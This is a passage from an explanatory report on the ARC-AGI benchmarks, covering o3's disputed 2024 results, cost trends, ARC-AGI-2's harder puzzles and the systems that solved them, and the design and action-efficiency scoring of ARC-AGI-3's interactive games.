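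Much of this was conjecture, since OpenAI had not published how the system worked. In September, ARC Prize had described o1 as a move from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, still within the old approach of fitting a curve to training data. In December, Chollet credited the whole o-series, including o1, with overcoming that limitation. Scores had risen a great deal in those three months, but OpenAI had released hardly any new information about how the models worked.

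Ord was less impressed. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, he pointed out that nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same cost per puzzle. Even o3's cheaper setting used more than ten times the compute of o1's cheapest, so some of the jump from 32% to 75.7% may have come from the extra compute. The shape of the curve also doesn't settle whether a model is reasoning or guessing. Ord compared o1's chart with *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study in which researchers ran language models up to thousands of times and kept the best answer. Accuracy in that study also rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but he thought OpenAI's published data offered little evidence for this. He would have counted a steeper curve, or one that levelled off at a higher score,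 as real progress.

The original chart, on which o3 seemed to perform better per dollar than o1, is a better guide than Ord's conclusion that o3 was barely above o1's trend. Ord reached that conclusion after ARC Prize raised its cost estimate for o3 tenfold in March 2025, but the December 2025 estimate is only a third higher than the original one.

Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud, of the Lab42 AI Research Institute in Davos, made the fullest case that o3 relied on brute force. They argue that ARC puzzles have two features that most real problems lack. First, every rule combines operations from a small, fixed set, such as mirroring a grid or recolouring a shape, so a solver never has to find its own way of representing the problem. Second, the examples come with their answers, so a solver can test any number of candidate rules before submitting a solution. On this account, o3 solved the puzzles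 by *massive trialling* of known operations. That method would be of no use to someone who has one chance to steer a car through a bend, and on an unfamiliar coffee machine each wrong combination of buttons would spoil a drink.

They define intelligence as the ability to achieve diverse goals in diverse worlds efficiently and with little knowledge, and conclude that o3's score reflects knowledge and computing power rather than intelligence. They would prefer to test systems in several unknown simulated worlds, with a different goal in each. In one example, the system has an alien body on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe and has to produce a chemical element.

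This is a convincing criticism of the benchmark, which lets a solver test guesses without penalty, unlike a game in which actions count against the player. It is weaker as an account of o3. Pfister and Jud had no independent evidence of how o3 worked and relied on Chollet's description of a search through an enormous number of paths. They also attribute the high score to extensive computing power, but o3 reached 75.7% with six samples, and increasing that to 1,024 added less than 12 points. Each sample may still have involved plenty of trial and error, since a chain of 56,000 tokens has room for dozens of guesses. But people try out rules too, and ARC Prize describes them as seeing a handful of possible solutions and checking each one. So the disagreement is about how many guesses a solver needs and where good guesses come from, and the December 2024 scores don't show either.

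Part of the jump may also have come from o3 keeping track of large grids more accurately. A text model receives a grid as a long string of digits, in which vertically adjacent cells may be dozens of tokens apart. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, anokas doubled every row and column of a puzzle that the small reasoning model o1-mini could solve. The rule was hardly any more difficult, but o1-mini now failed consistently. If this result is typical, the low scores of earlier models understated their ability to infer rules.

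### Training on the public puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize it had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 of its 400 puzzles. OpenAI gave no further details. ARC Prize marked the results as "tuned" and noted that it had not tested a version without this training. Ord thought the training alone could explain why o3 was slightly above o1's trend on the revised cost chart.

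The rules allowed training on these puzzles. ARC Prize publishes them so that solvers can learn the format and the core knowledge priors, and the 2024 contest teams had trained on far more. The test puzzles were different. As a rough check for overfitting, ARC Prize treats a score as suspect if the public and semi-private results differ by more than ten points. For o3, the gap was 7.1 points with six samples and 4 with 1,024.

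The training matters more for the comparison with earlier models. Ord notes that the o1 models had no such tuning. Part of the jump from 5% to 75.7% therefore comes from familiarity with ARC puzzles rather than greater general ability. OpenAI could have measured how much by testing the same model without training on the 300 puzzles, but it published no such result.

### The o3 that customers got

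OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, it answered only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and the testers counted the missing seven as wrong.

At the high setting, o3 answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were for easier puzzles. Answers that took longer were more often wrong, and on puzzles that both settings solved, the high setting used more tokens to reach the same grid. More reasoning does not help with a puzzle the model can already solve, and a very long chain of reasoning is often a sign that the model is stuck.

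OpenAI confirmed that the released model was not the one ARC Prize had tested in December. The released model had less test-time compute available, could process images, and had been adapted for chat and other products. It was also not trained directly on ARC-AGI, although its training data probably included some of the public puzzles from the internet. Because the models differed in so many ways, the fall from 75.7% to 53% can't be attributed to the lack of ARC training alone. It does show that the December scores applied to a particular model using a particular amount of compute, a combination customers could not buy.

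The released o3's score of 53% was about the same as that of the best contest systems of 2024, but o3 was built for general use. It had no hand-written library of grid operations and did not update its weights for each puzzle. ARC Prize found that other models using a single chain of thought tended to score no higher than about 30%. But o3 scored below 3% on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

### Higher scores at a fraction of the cost

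In January 2025 Ord estimated that the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year as algorithms improve and hardware gets cheaper. At that rate, o3's 1,024-sample result would take about five years to become as cheap as paying a person, which he put at $3 per puzzle. He guessed that it would happen within six years, but it took less than two.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
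|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples (December 2024) | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3 preview, 6 samples (December 2024) | 75.7% | $27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 75% | $0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (by February 2026) | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 98% | $0.52 |

The Gemini 3 Pro result comes from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), and the next three come from Vahdati and colleagues. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports the last one in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Human labour is no longer much cheaper than AI on these puzzles. ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle, while Vahdati and colleagues estimate 30 to 60 cents, counting only a minute or two of work at the median wage.

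ARC Prize described the step from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro as a 390-fold gain in efficiency within a year. Vahdati and colleagues think most of that gain came from taking fewer samples per puzzle rather than from more efficient reasoning. They infer this from the o3 runs and did not measure how many samples GPT-5.2 Pro used. Fewer samples could well explain the lower price, but not the higher score, since o3's score fell by 12 points when it took six samples instead of 1,024. A model that takes few samples and still beats the 1,024-sample result must be producing the right grid more often per attempt, or be better at recognising it.

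The cheaper o3 run supports the same conclusion. Gemini 3 Pro matched its score eleven months later at about one fifty-fourth of the cost. Even if Gemini took one sample where o3 took six, a ninefold difference remains, to be explained by shorter reasoning and cheaper tokens. It is unclear how much of that comes from cheaper tokens, since companies set their prices as they like, and the estimated cost of o3 changed tenfold when a different price list was used.

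Making a huge number of attempts at test time therefore no longer plausibly explains high scores on ARC-AGI-1. A budget of 52 cents is too small for a thousand long attempts. At o3-pro's price, it would buy 6,500 tokens, about a ninth of one o3 sample, and at a tenth of that price it would buy little more than one sample.

But some of the computation may have moved into training, which the cost per puzzle does not include. Pfister and Jud had already objected that ARC-AGI limits the compute for solving puzzles but ignores the compute developers use beforehand. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, calculates from OpenAI's benchmark results that matching the gain from 100 times more test-time compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. However, a developer pays for the training only once, and each later puzzle then costs little to solve.

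Nobody outside the companies knows how much of that training involved ARC-like puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC colour names unprompted, which suggests that some of it did. Chollet's formula counts such practice as prior knowledge, which lowers the measured intelligence even if the model then needs few attempts. A model that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles and one that learns new rules quickly could both score 98% for 52 cents.

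## ARC-AGI-2: how a harder set of static puzzles was solved

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after o3's result on the first set. The new puzzles keep the old format of coloured grids, a few example pairs and two attempts per test input, but their rules are more complicated. No system scored above 3% in the first published tests. By July 2026 the best general models scored about 90%, and by December 2026 a program running offline on four modest graphics processors did too.

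### Rules that interact

Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles apply a single transformation, such as letting every object fall to the bottom of the grid, and people often see it at once. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe four ways in which the newer puzzles combine simple rules:

- *Several rules at once.* In one puzzle, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape.
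- *Steps that build on each other.* The solver places objects one after another, and the position of each depends on where the last one ended up. Nobody can say where the fifth goes without placing the first four.
- *Rules that depend on context.* The solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of a shape's outline determines which side.
- *Symbols defined within the puzzle.* A coloured rectangle with two holes can mean that every shape with two holes takes that colour. The symbol has no meaning outside the puzzle.

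Here is a small puzzle with a rule that depends on context. G is grey, R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty cell.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | `G.GGG..R` | `G.RRR..R` |
| Pair 2 | `GG.G...B` | `GG.B...B` |
| Pair 3 | `GGG.G..R` | `RRR.G..R` |

The last cell is a marker. If it is red, the longest grey block turns red, and if it is blue, the shortest grey block turns blue. Each half of the rule is easy, but a solver that always paints the longest block gets the second pair wrong.

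Combining rules also makes brute-force search harder, because each extra condition lengthens the program the search has to find. Icecuber's 2020 search system scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private puzzles and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2's. The ARChitects' 2024 test-time-training system scored 56% and 2.5% on the same two sets.

Search still works on some of the new puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a search program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. Hand-written detectors for core knowledge priors guide the search. The score is for public puzzles, so it is not directly comparable with icecuber's.

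### Solvable by at least two people

ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles on 407 people between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants worked alone at computers for 90 minutes and received a fixed payment plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They took an average of 2.7 minutes to complete a puzzle. How well they did was not clearly related to their occupation, programming experience or mathematical background.

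The organisers report that people can solve 100% of the final puzzles. By this they mean that at least two people solved each one, out of between two and ten who tried it. They had discarded the candidates that fewer than two people solved, so the 100% follows from how they chose the puzzles. It also says little about any one person. If only three in ten people can solve a puzzle, and ten try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

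1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 85%

and the puzzle would probably count as solvable.

The average results are a better guide to individual performance. Participants solved 66% of the test inputs they attempted, or 75% when the organisers averaged puzzle by puzzle. Both figures may be a little low, because anyone who looked at a puzzle for more than five seconds and moved on counted as having attempted it. A model that scores 90% therefore does better than the typical participant, although it falls short of the 100% often given as the human score.

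### From 3% to 90%

In May 2025, o3 and the smaller o3-mini shared the top score of 3.0%. Chollet and his co-authors treat scores below 5% as noise, since 3% of 120 puzzles is only three or four puzzles.

| Date | System | Hidden set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium reasoning setting | semi-private | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, offline | private | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | semi-private | 31% |
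| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | semi-private | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement loop | semi-private | 54% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | semi-private | 90.4% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, offline | private | 91.25% |

The figures for late 2025 come from ARC Prize's contest review (2025). Claude Opus 5's score comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the last result comes from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also scored above 90%, at a negligible cost per puzzle according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

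A few puzzles stayed unsolved for longer. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) shows one that was still unsolved in June 2026. A person might see it as a picture of spaceships with particles at the exhaust. The solver has to remove the particles from inside each ship and extend them from its nose.

### A refinement loop on the small puzzle

Much of the progress in 2025 came from refinement loops, which propose a solution, check it against feedback, revise it and repeat. Greenblatt's GPT-4o system already repaired its most promising programs in 2024. The company Poetiq built the best-known later example, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* outlines how it works. The underlying model writes code for each puzzle, and the solver runs the code, checks the result and has errors fixed. On the small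 puzzle above, such a loop might go as follows:

1. The model writes a program that paints the longest block red.
2. The solver runs it on the three example inputs. The program gets pairs 1 and 3 right but returns `RR.G...B` for pair 2.
3. The model receives the wrong output alongside the right one, notices the blue marker, and changes the program so that it paints the longest block in the marker's colour.
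4. The solver runs the new program, which returns `BB.G...B` for pair 2. The colour is now right but the block is wrong.
5. The model adds a condition, so that a blue marker selects the shortest block. This program reproduces all three outputs, and the solver runs it on the test input.
6. Other runs go through the same process independently, and the solver combines their answers.

The programs can be plain English instructions as well as computer code. Jeremy Berman's loop evolves English instructions, while Eric Pang's writes Python and builds up a library of useful functions. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists their ARC-AGI-2 scores as 29.4% and 26.0%.

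Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The score rose about 15 points for each tenfold increase in cost, in line with the trend that Vahdati and colleagues found across ARC systems. The model had often come close to the rule, and the loop helped it get the rule exactly right more often, without adding knowledge to its weights.

Reasoning models also refine their answers within their own chains of thought. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. They quote chains of thought in which a model detects a broken constraint and starts again, and they expected companies to build more of this refinement into their products. The July 2026 scores are consistent with that, but the companies have not published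 enough to show whether better refinement or better first guesses raised the scores.

A loop needs something to check its answers against, and ARC puzzles supply example outputs, a feature that Pfister and Jud criticised in the first set. When an observer objected that Poetiq's method might not transfer to real applications, the company replied that only the ARC solver was specialised and that the larger system behind it was meant for general use. ARC Prize takes a narrower view, that the reasoning systems of 2025 could reliably automate a task only if the underlying model knew the subject well and the task provided feedback that a program could verify.

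### Twelve hours offline

The Kaggle contest set much tighter limits. Each entry had 12 hours on four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors, without internet access, to solve 240 hidden puzzles. This comes to three minutes per puzzle, about as long as the average person took.

The 2025 competition drew 1,455 teams. The winning team, NVARC, was two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model, extending the ARChitects' test-time training with large numbers of synthetic puzzles. Their score was 24.03%, well short of the 85% needed for the grand prize, at about 20 cents per puzzle. NVIDIA (2025) presented the result as evidence that a small model could beat far larger and more expensive ones.

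A year later, four teams passed it. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25%. In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and his co-organisers had predicted that engineering would close the gap in accuracy, but that closing the gap in efficiency would take new scientific ideas. They were right about accuracy, but their prediction about efficiency looks doubtful if efficiency means cost per puzzle, since the 2026 entries ran on the same hardware as the 2025 ones. However, neither contest limits how much computation is used for training beforehand.

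Better open models account for part of the rise. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, describe 189 runs on the semi-private set with three downloadable models, and they show where the points came from:

| Model | Starting score | Best score | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC's grid model, 4 billion parameters | 28.96% | 34.86% | further training on real ARC puzzles, better scheduling |
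| Qwen3.8-27B, a general reasoning model | 26.81% | 44.03% | the procedure around the model |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 125 billion parameters | not reported | 56.67% | – |

The second model could write about 62,000 tokens per test input in the time allowed, a little more than o3 had used for one of its 1,024 samples. Nguyen and Trinh gave every input one long attempt before giving any a second. After each answer, the model also wrote a Python program. If the program reproduced all the example outputs, its result on the test input was likely to be right and could serve as the second attempt. These measures raised the model's score to about the 42.4% that ARC Prize had measured for it without a time limit. Most of the gain therefore came from getting the model to do within 12 hours what it could already do with more time.

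Memory was the obstacle for the largest model, which consists of many small sub-networks called *experts*, only a few of which process each token. Nguyen and Trinh removed up to 216 of the 512 experts in every layer, mostly those that contributed little on coding and ARC material, and used the freed memory to work on more puzzles at once. Their score of 56.67% is still almost 35 points below the winning score, although the two were measured on different hidden sets, so their approach explains only part of the improvement since 2025.

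### Very small networks

Networks thousands of times smaller than a large language model produced some of the most surprising results. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has seven million parameters and solves 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. It builds on an earlier design, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and won first prize for papers in the 2025 contest.

The network keeps three things in memory: the input grid x, its current answer y, and a set of numbers z that serves as scratch paper. It first updates z several times using x, y and the current z, then updates y using the old y and the new z. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times, so later cycles can correct earlier mistakes. This is also a refinement loop, but nothing outside the network checks the answer.

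The training is just as important. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how this family of networks is usually trained. Each example pair from every puzzle becomes a separate training example, including pairs from the evaluation puzzles, whose test outputs stay hidden. Rotations, reflections and recolourings expand each puzzle to 1,000 versions. The network does not see the example pairs when it answers, so the rule must already be in its weights. Before it can solve a new puzzle, a developer has to train it on that puzzle's example pairs.

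Plain networks of similar size do about as well. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer, the standard architecture of language models, from scratch in an hour and a half. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The network uses a learned vector for each puzzle to determine which rule to apply. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 17% on ARC-AGI-2 for a 75-million-parameter transformer that preserves the two-dimensional layout of the grids. These results make it unlikely that recursion is the main reason for the Tiny Recursive Model's score. A more likely explanation is training on many transformed copies of the example pairs, which all these systems use in some form.

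CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, relies least on prior training. It has 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights and trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes. It looks for the shortest description that can reproduce the puzzle's grids, on the principle that a short description has to use the puzzle's rule. It solves at least 20% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

By the end of 2026, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard, according to Faisal. Gemini 3 Pro had scored less a year earlier. A model that small can hold very little of a large language model's general knowledge, so scoring in the thirties on this test does not require that knowledge.

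On Chollet's definition, a system that starts with little knowledge and learns a puzzle's rule from three examples deserves more credit than a large model with the same score. The small networks start with random weights, but their developers give them knowledge of ARC by building in the puzzles' symmetries and training them on the public puzzles, which according to Vakde contain every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles. The definition also averages over a range of tasks, and these networks can do only one kind.

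### Practice on similar puzzles

Small networks do have one advantage as evidence, because everyone can know what they were trained on. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) points out that this is not true of large language models.

ARC Prize believes that companies' models have overfitted both puzzle sets, though it can't tell whether the companies intended this. Its published evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour names without being prompted. The model could have learned the names from practising on thousands of puzzles or from public discussions and code, and knowing them doesn't help anyone find a puzzle's rule. ARC Prize says it does not know how much familiarity with ARC raises scores.

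Leaked answers are unlikely to be the main reason for scores near 90%, because the winning offline program did just as well on the private puzzles. The organisers matched the sets so that average human accuracy differs by at most one percentage point, and they did not reveal private scores until the contest was over. In the ARC-AGI-1 contests, by contrast, they had given out an estimated 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles, which teams could use to adjust their systems.

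A private set doesn't protect against practice on similar puzzles, though. If developers generate enough puzzles from the same basic ideas, a hidden puzzle will probably resemble one the model has already solved. Generating puzzles this way is sometimes called *dense sampling* of the space of possible tasks. NVARC trained on 3.26 million synthetic samples, including transformed copies.

Generating many puzzles does not seem to be enough on its own. Nguyen and Trinh wrote 12,000 rules as programs, checked that each behaved differently from the others, and generated 95,993 puzzles from them. None of the models they trained on these puzzles did better than the one they trained on 1,920 real ones. The synthetic puzzles were obviously different from ARC's. For example, the output had the same dimensions as the input in 10% of the synthetic pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set.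 Practice may help only if the puzzles are similar to those people design, or NVARC's model may already have learned what it could from synthetic puzzles, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

### The right grid from the wrong rule

Even a model that has never practised can produce the right grid for a reason the designer did not intend. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* by asking models for the rule as well as the grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the same format as ARC-AGI-2 but simpler. Each puzzle is about one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", so the researchers knew which idea a good solver should find.

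They gave the puzzles to three models of 2025, once as grids of numbers and once as images. People had done the same puzzles as images in an earlier study, scoring 73.0%. Each model and each person had one attempt, and the models in this table used a medium amount of reasoning:

| Model | Numbers | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
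| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

The researchers then classified the rules by hand. They called a rule *correct-intended* if it fitted the examples using the idea the designer intended, *correct-unintended* if it fitted them in some other way, and *incorrect* if it did not fit them. One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects, and Claude's rule did that. Gemini's rule sorted the shapes by size, then by the number that stands for their colour, and removed the first two. This fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test.

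In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to list the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. By luck, this gave the right grid. It would have counted as a success on ARC-AGI, although the rule would probably fail if someone rearranged the colours.

When the puzzles were given as numbers, the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did, even where the models' output grids were as accurate as people's. When the puzzles were given as images, the models' grids were nearly always wrong, but a substantial share of their rules were the intended ones, so the models had often understood the puzzle but failed to draw the answer. The output grid matched the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, which suggests that the models didn't just make up the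 rules afterwards.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair. People saw colours, but the models saw digits, which unlike colours have a natural order. Sorting shapes by colour number seems strange only to someone who knows that the numbers are arbitrary. The earlier study also recorded people's rules only for puzzles they solved. All three models are much weaker than those that score 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

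Unintended rules that happen to give the right answer may also be rarer on ARC-AGI-2. Its grids are larger and its rules interact, so a wrong rule would have to produce many more correct cells by coincidence. But ARC Prize scores only the grid, and its published results don't show how often a model that gets the grid right has found the intended rule. A tester could easily check for one kind of unintended rule by giving the model the same puzzle with the colours renumbered at random. The intended rule would still work, but a model that relied on the order of the numbers would often fail.

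## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions and how they are scored

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games without instructions that ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026. The solver has to gather its own evidence and work out the goal, whereas in the grid puzzles the designer chooses the evidence and the solver knows from the start that it has to produce a grid.

Chollet had wanted an interactive test since 2019, and ARC Prize's belief that companies' models had overfitted the static puzzles made the change more urgent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reviews a trial with three public and three hidden games. It also argues that a finished grid shows only whether the solver found the answer, while in a game testers can also count how many actions the player needed, which indicates how much evidence it used.

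*ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities that the games should test:

- *Exploration* is getting information by acting, because nobody supplies examples.
- *Modelling* is building a world model from what the player observes.
- *Goal-setting* is working out which future states are worth reaching when nobody has said what the goal is.
- *Planning and execution* is finding a series of actions that leads to the goal, and changing course when something unexpected happens.

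In the strip game from the first section, exploration means pressing A twice instead of alternating A and B, and modelling means working out the Step rule. If the game had a hidden goal, goal-setting would mean guessing that the square should reach, say, cell 7, and planning would mean pressing A until it gets there. A player who fails at any of the four usually fails the level, so we can't tell from a low score which one was missing.

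### One turn

According to the paper and ARC Prize's interface documentation, a turn goes like this:

1. The player receives a *frame*, a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. If the last action set something in motion, the player gets a series of frames that show the movement.
2. The player also gets a list of the available actions. Depending on the game, these include up to five keys, a click on any cell, and an undo. Four of the keys correspond to up, down, left and right, and the fifth does something specific to the game, such as rotating an object.
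3. The player chooses one action. For a click, it also gives the two coordinates of the cell, each from 0 to 63.
4. The game moves to its next state and waits. Nothing changes while the player thinks, so fast reactions don't help.

The player can also restart the current level. A restart counts as an action and can't take the player back to an earlier level, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

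Players can see from the list of actions that clicking is possible, but not which cells respond. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, point out that a click game therefore offers 4,096 actions at every turn, while a game with arrow keys offers four. The only sign of success is that the next level begins. The model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. Human testers got the same prompt.

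The six games in the trial involved no chance, so the current state s and the action a always determined the next state, s′ = f(s, a). However, the frame may not show the whole state, so pressing the same key at two identical frames could have different results. ARC Prize's checking software also tracks hidden state.

### The game ls20, level by level

ARC Prize gives its games four-character names so that the names don't hint at the rules. In ls20, one of the public games, the player moves around a map and has to bring a symbol to a door. The door opens only if the symbol matches the one it requires. Rudakov and colleagues describe how the levels of the trial version build on each other:

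| Level | What is new | What the player has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A map, a door, and an object that changes the symbol's shape | Which object the keys move, what the changing object does, and that the door needs a matching shape |
| 2 | Items that refill the player's energy | That every move uses energy, and that a detour can restore it |
| 3 | The symbol's colour | That shape and colour must both match |
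| Last | A view of only part of the map | How to explore and remember what is out of sight |

The trial version had eight levels, and the current one has seven. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, notes that the symbol's rotation also has to match. By then the player has to plan a route through several changing objects and check before each stage that enough energy will remain to reach the next refill.

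Sawtell-Rickson wrote partial solutions by hand for two of the trial games and noticed how much he understood without thinking. He knew at once that the small purple squares in a row at the top of ls20 stood for the remaining moves, and that they would stay in place and disappear one by one. When he showed ChatGPT the same screen, it mistook three red squares in the corner for the buttons of a computer window. They probably stand for lives, since ls20 gives the player three. About 80% of his code dealt with reading the screen rather than solving the game, so a low score may partly reflect trouble seeing the grid.

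Other games have quite different rules. In ft09, the player clicks tiles to change their colours. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. In later levels the patterns overlap, so a tile may have to satisfy two of them, and some controls change several tiles at once. A player who understands the patterns still has to find an order of clicks in which fixing one tile doesn't spoil another.

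ARC Prize wants later levels to be harder because they combine ideas from earlier ones, not because they are bigger or more obscure. Later levels therefore also test what the player learned. In ls20, a player might clear level 1 with the rule "touch the object once, then go to the door", which fails as soon as a symbol needs two changes. In another public game, wa30, the agent studied in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) won the first level on the theory that the game was about pushing boxes, then failed the second because it relied on the same theory. A win on one level is thus weak evidence of a correct world model. Wins across several levels with different layouts and new mechanics are stronger evidence, because a rule that merely fitted the first level will probably fail on a later one.

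### Building and checking the games

An in-house studio writes the games in Python. Each begins as a written concept that the whole team reviews. A developer then builds a prototype, which is played by colleagues and then by outside testers. Every game must have at least six levels and more than one mechanic. The first level is a deliberately easy tutorial.

The designers also want each game to be new, and they have a practical test for this. They write a program that solves game A, another that solves game B, and a third that solves both. If |A|, |B| and |AB| are the lengths of the three programs, the games are probably too similar when

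|AB| ≤ ½ (|A| + |B|)

Suppose the programs for A and B each have 200 lines. If a single 200-line program solves both games, the games fail the test. If the two programs share half their code, the joint program has about 300 lines, and the games pass. The test therefore rejects near-duplicates but allows games to share much of their code.

The test hardly works when one game needs a much longer program than the other. A program that solves both games also solves the more complicated one, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program for that game alone. If the shortest programs for the two games have 300 and 100 lines, the joint program would have to fit into 200 lines, which is impossible because it needs at least 300. In practice, programmers rarely find the shortest program, so the test may catch a few more pairs than this suggests.

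Automated players then press buttons at random. They should not win any level in a run of up to 50,000 steps, and they must not win any level after the tutorial in a run of 1,000,000 steps. Another run of 1,000,000 steps tests for crashes and for errors in the hidden state.

The studio also maps each level as a network of states connected by actions. From this map it can calculate, or at least bound, the probability that random play will win. The official limit of one win in 10,000 tries evidently doesn't apply strictly to first levels, since random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries. ARC Prize accepts occasional lucky wins on tutorial levels and gives them little weight in the score.

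Random play is the weakest form of search, though. A program that records which actions it has tried and where they led wastes far fewer moves. ARC Prize conceded after the trial that some of the games had been too easy to solve this way.

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize published about ten puzzles for every one it kept hidden, and developers trained on them. For ARC-AGI-3, it kept 110 of the 135 games hidden. The public games, in which *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels, serve only as a demonstration, and ARC Prize does not report scores on them on its official leaderboard. Because the hidden games use largely different mechanics from the public ones, training on thousands of imitations of the public games should help less than training on imitations of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, though inventing a wider range of practice games might still help.

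### The scoring formula

The score, *Relative Human Action Efficiency* (RHAE), compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline. Only inputs to the game count as actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the current documentation, gives the score for a completed level l as

S_l = min( 1.15, (h_l / a_l)² )

where h_l is the number of actions in the human baseline and a_l is the number the agent took. An agent that matches the baseline gets 1, and one that takes twice as many actions gets 0.25. A level that it doesn't complete scores 0.

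The score for a game is a weighted average, with the level number as the weight. For a game of n levels of which the agent completes the first k, it is

E = min( (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·S_n) / (1 + 2 + … + n) )

The first term in the brackets caps the score for an unfinished game, so an agent can't make up for levels it didn't complete by being very fast on the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

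Here is an example with three levels, fewer than any real game has. The agent matches people on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the second and never completes the third.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

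The game score is 1.50 / 6 = 25%, which is below the ceiling of (1 + 2) / 6 = 50%. If the agent had been fast enough to score 1.15 on both completed levels, the average would have been 57.5%, and the ceiling would have reduced the game score to 50%.

ARC Prize scores each level separately because levels differ greatly in length. In vc33, a game about moving liquid-like blocks between containers, level 1 takes fewer than five actions and level 6 about 50. If the score added up all the actions, five wasted moves on level 6 would count for more than everything the player did on level 1. ARC Prize also gives early levels less weight because a system might win them by luck. In a game with five levels, the first counts for a fifteenth of the score and the last for a third.

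### What people achieved

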